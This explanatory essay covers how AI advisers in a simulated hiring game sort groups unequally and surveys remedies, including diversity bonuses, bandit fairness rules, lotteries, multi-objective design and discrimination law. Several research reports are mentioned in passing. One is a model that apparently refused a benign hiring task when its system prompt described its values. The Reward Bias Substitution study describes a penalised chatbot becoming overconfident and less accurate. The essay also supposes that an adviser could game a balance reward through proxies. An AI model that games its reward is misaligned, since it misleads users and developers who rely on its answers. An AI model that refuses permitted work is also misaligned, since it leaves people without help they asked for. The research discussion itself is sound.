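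The hiring game belongs in the middle column. The true reward favours no group, so according to the proof, no amount of optimisation pressure should change any group's share, yet the leading models sorted the groups sharply. The proof doesn't cover this case because it treats the reward of each answer as fixed and known. Here the adviser has to estimate the rewards from results, and its own choices determine which estimates improve.

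In this case it seems more natural to say that the adviser creates the bias than that it amplifies one. Before the game starts, nobody could find the coming inequality in the instructions, the success rates or the names of the groups, and the next run will probably favour a different group. The adviser does amplify the luck of the first few hires, but calling that luck "bias" stretches the word. "Amplifies" fits the version with real ethnic groups, where the pattern was largely the same in every run.

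Most of the other mechanisms also fit the amplifier reading. The hospital's software favoured White patients because its target did, and a social network promotes angry posts because they attract clicks. In the example with two test-score distributions, the difference is in the test before anyone sets a cut-off. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer also enlarges a difference in the reward, though the 60/40 split behind that difference is real and nobody has made an error.

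If the reward contains the bias, a developer can look for it before training, as Shapira and colleagues did, and can often predict which way stronger optimisation will push. If the process creates the bias, the developer will find nothing wrong with the reward and has to look for the bias in the results of repeated runs.

### When a better optimiser explores more

A better optimiser might also do less harm, since finding the best option sometimes requires trying unfamiliar ones. Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how good the familiar option is. Suppose an adviser knows that Tufas succeed at rate r but knows nothing about Wekis, and so treats every success rate for them as equally likely. Hiring a Weki instead of a Tufa then produces r − 0.5 fewer successes on average. Even knowing the Wekis' rate exactly would raise each later hire's chance of success by only (1 − r)²/2 on average,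 because the knowledge helps only if Wekis turn out to be better than Tufas.

| Tufas' success rate | Cost of one try | Most that it can gain per later hire | Later hires needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.080 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.031 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.005 | 80 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.001 | 360 |

With Tufas at 90% and fewer than 40 rounds left, the best possible adviser never tries a Weki, so it ends up knowing as little about Wekis as the greedy adviser does. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske similarly argue that even people who make optimal decisions can form wrong impressions when exploring has a downside. Making the adviser cleverer does not help if too few rounds remain for it to benefit from what it would learn.

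If Tufas succeed 60% of the time, the better optimiser now has the advantage. A greedy adviser may still choose them forever. One that plans ahead will try the other groups almost at once and find that they succeed 90% of the time, so it will fill more posts and its estimates will be more accurate. It may then neglect the Tufas, but this time for a reason that the evidence supports.

The models' results give this some support. Having the models reason before answering did little to reduce sorting when the success rate was 90%, but generally reduced it when the rate was 10%. At that lower rate, an adviser who followed the evidence would soon have moved on from any group.

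## Changing the objective to reduce the bias

If the mayor of Toma City wants a mixed city, the obvious remedy is to tell the adviser. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, each a small change to the hiring game's instructions.

One version added the sentence "Try to be fair in your decisions." Another used the system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation, to describe the model as an assistant that values equality and fairness, among other things. A third gave Toma City a shared norm of valuing diversity. The fourth changed the objective itself by having the mayor pay an extra bonus for variety, which shrank each time the adviser hired from a group it had already used for that job.

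Only the bonus worked across most models. With it, almost every combination of model and prompting method scored below 0.25, the level of random hiring, on the stratification index. The models sorted less than people who played for the same bonus. Gemini, however, kept sorting. The other three changes sometimes helped, but much less, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer when the system prompt described its values.

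### How the bonus works

Each hire earns 1 for success or 0 for failure, plus a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier hires from the same group in the same class of job. If the adviser has hired one Tufa in the lawyers' class, hiring a second Tufa earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 on average, while hiring someone from an untried group earns an average of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9.

A greedy adviser has to estimate the success rates, which are all 90%. After one success with the Tufas, it estimates their rate at 0.67 and every other group's at 0.5. The Tufas then score 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17 and each other group scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the adviser still switches. It no longer needs a separate incentive to explore in order to try the other groups.

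Over ten vacancies in a class, the total bonus is largest, at 6.67 points, when the groups get 3, 3, 2 and 2 posts. If one group takes all ten, it is 2.93 points. Across the four classes, the mixed city earns an expected 62.7 points and the segregated city 47.7. Without the bonus, both earn 36.

An adviser who collected the whole bonus could have an index of about 0.03. The models that scored below the random level of 0.25 must have been balancing their hires deliberately, which is good evidence that they followed the new objective.

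More even hiring under the bonus is weak evidence about the models' beliefs, because the bonus rewards almost exactly the evenness that the index measures. A model that rates Wekis as poor doctors would still hire a few for the extra points. The bonus could improve beliefs as a side effect, since the adviser now sees results for every group. If all ten hires in a class succeed, a greedy adviser who hired only Tufas estimates their success rate at 0.92 and every other group's at 0.50. An adviser who spread the hires evenly estimates 0.80 for some groups and 0.75 for the rest. Researchers could test whether the bonus improves language models' beliefs by withdrawing it halfway through the game and seeing whether the sorting returns.

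### Payment or clear instructions

Wu and colleagues think the bonus worked because it made the incentive concrete and measurable. But the models were given only a description of the bonus in words, not the formula, and their feedback after each hire was still just 1 point or 0. They could not have learned from that feedback that varied hiring earned a bonus, so they must have acted on the description.

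That description was also the most specific of the four. "Fair" can mean several things, and a model that has watched Tufas succeed as doctors may think it fair to hire the candidate with the best record. The bonus specified the behaviour the mayor wanted. Testing an unpaid instruction to spread each class of job evenly among the villages would separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being specific. If the instruction worked as well as the bonus, a clear request would be enough without payment.

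The description of the bonus refers to earlier hires for "that job", but the formula counts hires in the whole class. Doctors and teachers belong to the same class, so an adviser could earn the full bonus while giving every doctor's post to Tufas and every teacher's post to Wekis. The index would not show this split either, because it is also calculated by class.

### What the bonus costs when groups differ

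In Toma City the bonus doesn't reduce the number of successful hires, because the groups are equally able. Suppose that one group succeeds 90% of the time in some class of job and another 75%. Each hire from the weaker group then means 0.15 fewer successful hires on average. The bonus outweighs that loss when the weaker group has no hires and the stronger has one (a difference of 0.50), or when they have one and two (0.17). When they have two and three, the difference is only 0.08, so the stronger group is chosen.

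The next table shows how the bonus affects an adviser who knows all the success rates. Each class has ten vacancies and a different best group.

| Success rates in each class | Hires per class with the bonus | Successful hires of 40, no bonus | Successful hires of 40, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 36 | 33.4 |
| 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 36 | 31.2 |
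| 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 36 | 26.4 |

In the second row, hiring at random would produce 33 successes, so knowing the rates barely helps the adviser. In the last row, the adviser makes three hires per class despite expecting them to fail, because the mayor pays the bonus whether or not the hire succeeds. Paying the bonus only for successful hires would fix this particular problem.

Wu and colleagues tested the bonus in a game where each group secretly suited one class of job. It lowered the success rate there by penalising correct choices. They conclude that knowing when to use such a bonus is as much of a problem as designing one. This seems right, but the mayor would need to know whether the groups differ before deciding whether to use it, and forty rounds are too few to find out.

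The bonus also fades quickly. After 100 hires from a group in one class, it is worth 0.01, less than the usual chance difference between two groups' records. An employer that makes thousands of hires would have to restart the count from time to time, or small differences in the records would again determine who gets hired.

### Paying for information

Strictly speaking, Wu and colleagues' bonus rewards variety, though they describe it as an incentive to explore. An adviser who already knew every success rate would still earn the bonus, despite having nothing left to explore.

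The upper-confidence method rewards uncertainty instead. Its bonus shrinks more slowly and is still about 0.35 after the adviser has tried each of four groups 100 times. This keeps the adviser checking groups that had bad luck early on. When the groups differ, the method's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

This is the right kind of remedy for selective feedback, but it does not guarantee any particular distribution of posts among groups. If Tufas really are one percentage point better, the method will eventually give them nearly every post.

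### Fairness rules for bandit problems

Several researchers have built fairness into the learning method. Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a learner should never give a worse option a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. At first there is no data to show which option is better, so the learner has to treat options equally until there is enough to tell them apart. Their method keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option. It chooses at random among the options whose ranges overlap with the leading option's range, either directly or through a chain of other overlapping ranges.

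This caution slows learning. Joseph and colleagues proved that with k options, a learner that obeys the rule may need on the order of k³ rounds before it can do much better than chance. For four groups k³ is 64, but each class of job in Toma City has only ten vacancies. An adviser following this rule would therefore hire at random throughout, which loses nothing if the groups are equal.

Once the ranges separate, the rule allows the learner to choose the better option every time, however small its advantage. Yang Liu and colleagues (2017) wanted similar options to have similar chances of being chosen even then. Under their rule, the probability of choosing an option equals its chance of doing best on that occasion. A Tufa with a 91% success rate and a Weki with a 90% rate would usually both succeed. If ties count half to each, the Tufa gets 50.5% of the posts.

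Thompson sampling is similar, but it chooses each option with the probability that it has the best success *rate*, which approaches 100% for the best option as evidence builds up. After nine Tufa successes and no other hires, it picks a Tufa applicant next 77% of the time. Simulating a single success or failure for each applicant, then choosing at random among those with the best result, lowers this to 43%.

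Lequn Wang and colleagues (2021) made each option's share proportional to its merit, and let the designer decide how merit depends on the success rate. The table compares these rules for two groups with success rates of 90% and 75%, once the learner knows those rates.

| Rule | Stronger group's share | Successes per 100 hires |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better group | 100% | 90.0 |
| Chance of doing best on the occasion (Liu) | 57.5% | 83.6 |
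| Proportional to the success rate (Wang) | 54.5% | 83.2 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 82.5 |

If the designer defined merit as the tenth power of the success rate, the stronger group's share of the posts in the third row would change to 86%. The designer could not work out which definition is right by collecting more hiring data.

These rules suit ties and near-ties that a learner discovers through its own choices. They all treat the measured success rate as the correct measure of merit, so they don't help when people dispute that measure. A hospital that used one of them with medical costs as its target would still allocate places by the wrong measure.

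### Drawing lots

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that organisations which use machine learning to allocate scarce goods should often do so partly at random. An applicant who scores slightly lower than another still has a claim to the job, and a strict ranking gives that claim no weight. Strict rankings can also reject the same people repeatedly.

Choosing by lottery among nearly equal applicants loses few successful hires. Suppose 20 applicants for ten posts have predicted chances of success between 80% and 82%. Drawing lots instead of taking the top ten loses at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful hires on average. The lottery can greatly help someone just below the cut-off. If four employers use the same software and cut-off, all four reject that person. If each employer instead holds its own draw and gives the person an even chance, the probability of four rejections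 is 1 in 16.

Lotteries therefore deal well with ties. They also help a little with selective feedback, since the employer sees results for people it would otherwise have passed over. But someone has to decide how close candidates must be to count as near-equal, and if the software underrates Wekis badly enough, they will never get into the draw. A lottery also gives equal chances rather than equal results, so a mayor who wanted every village represented among the doctors might still be disappointed.

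### Keeping several goals apart

The diversity bonus combines two goals into one number, which limits what a designer can ask for. Suppose one hiring plan scores 10 for successful hires and 0 for balance, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Any weighted average gives the third plan 4 and at least one of the others 5 or more, so the third plan is never chosen. A designer who keeps the two scores separate can require at least 3 on each and then choose the qualifying plan with the most successful hires.

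Strict priorities cause a similar difficulty. If the objective deducts a fixed number of points for breaking the law, enough successful hires will outweigh the penalty.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) goes further and argues that an AI system should first work out which goals apply in the situation, then decide which are preferences it may trade off and which it must treat as constraints. It can also ask for clarification, refuse, or pass the decision to a person. In Toma City, the adviser could then ask the mayor, "Do you mind who gets which job?", which isn't an option in the hiring game.

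They accept that a single score can be enough if it meets three conditions. The score must rank actions much as the responsible people would. Following it must rarely break a constraint that applies. Neither the ranking nor the rate of broken constraints may get much worse under stress tests, such as unusual cases or attempts to trick the system.

They also prove that fixed weights can fail however well one chooses them. Suppose a company uses the same software in two countries to compare two equally qualified applicants, one of them from an under-represented group. The scores for merit and balance are the same in both countries, but one country's law allows the employer to favour that applicant and the other's forbids it. A formula that uses only the scores must give the same ranking in both countries, so its ranking will be wrong in one of them.

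The proof is correct, but its result is modest because adding the law to the inputs removes the problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real difficulty is deciding which facts about the situation should count.

Of the designs here, this one fits best where people disagree about the answer or which measure to use. A chatbot that can ask whose home the party is in doesn't have to guess the rule about shoes. A hospital that sees avoidable costs and illness in separate columns can at least discuss the trade-off, though somebody still has to decide which matters more.

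### When correcting one bias creates another

When a reward favours something irrelevant, such as long answers, developers often add a penalty for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can shift the problem to another feature. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a public reward model and a length penalty. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs of each.

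| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and gave correct answers less often, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused these changes.

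Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure that moved from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to favour. A simpler explanation may be that caveats take up words, so a chatbot that has to be brief may drop them first. The results for users would be the same, but the remedy might differ, since a developer could exempt caveats from the length penalty.

A developer may not notice the damage, because the usual check applies the corrected reward to a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers cannot use this check to distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set. In their proof, the same corrected reward leads to each of these outcomes, depending on which chatbot the developer trains with it. The harm appears only in the answers the chatbot gives after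 training.

They recommend using the corrected reward to train models or select answers, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. They acknowledge that their own recommended procedure can rule out new biases only among the features somebody thought to measure.

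Something similar may have happened with bias between groups. Knowledge at Wharton reports on research in which language models rated women and people of colour above White men. The researchers warn that this may be an overcorrection from later training and should not count as a fix. Morla and colleagues found small differences in the same direction. Neither result identifies the cause. The adviser could game a reward for balance between the villages of Toma City in much the same way, by sorting people by age or schooling instead.

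### Who may decide

By paying this bonus, the mayor defines a fair city as one with equal numbers from each village, which is only one of the things "fair" could mean. The instructions never give the villages' sizes. If 70% of residents were Tufas and 10% were Wekis, choosing equal numbers of doctors from each village would make a Weki seven times as likely as a Tufa to become one. Many Tufas would object, and the success rates could not be used to settle whether that was fair.

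When all the outcomes score the same, the person who runs the system has no special expertise in choosing among them, which is a good reason to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the results. José Ramón Enríquez, Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland have argued that AI could help large numbers of people deliberate without replacing their judgement, in a position paper listed in *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability*, a session programme from ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They write about democratic debate in general, so applying the idea to a model's objective extends their argument.

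A vote also lets the majority decide for everyone, so a village with 70% of the votes could choose the rule that suits it. Giving the affected groups a guaranteed say would protect the smaller ones, but could cause deadlock. Both arrangements require people to know that a system is making decisions about them. Stanford HAI describes AI hiring tools as widely used, highly consequential and opaque to the public, and considers that combination unacceptable.

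The law limits what anyone may choose. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to select people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. National origin includes ancestry, so a real employer who copied the mayor's bonus would probably break the law. A 1991 amendment also bans adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by group. That rules out both of the more accurate selection rules in the earlier test-score example when the groups are defined by race or sex.

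American employers can face discrimination claims from both minority and majority groups. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. To justify discarding the exam, the city would have needed strong evidence that using it risked liability for discrimination. In June 2025 the Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard when they sue. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects without intent, but workers can still bring such cases themselves under a statute that the order can't repeal.

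British law comes closer to treating a tie as a special case. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if the candidates are equally qualified. The employer must decide case by case, and may not have a general policy of favouring the group. The European Court of Justice ruled similarly in 1997, allowing a preference for equally qualified women as long as the employer considered each candidate individually. A bonus that software applies automatically to every hire would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

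Employers have more freedom with remedies that apply the same rule to every applicant. They can draw lots among nearly equal applicants without considering group membership, explore applicants whose individual prospects are uncertain, or replace a target that understates some people's merit. Lawyers disagree about how much weight an employer may give to effects on particular groups when choosing among such rules.
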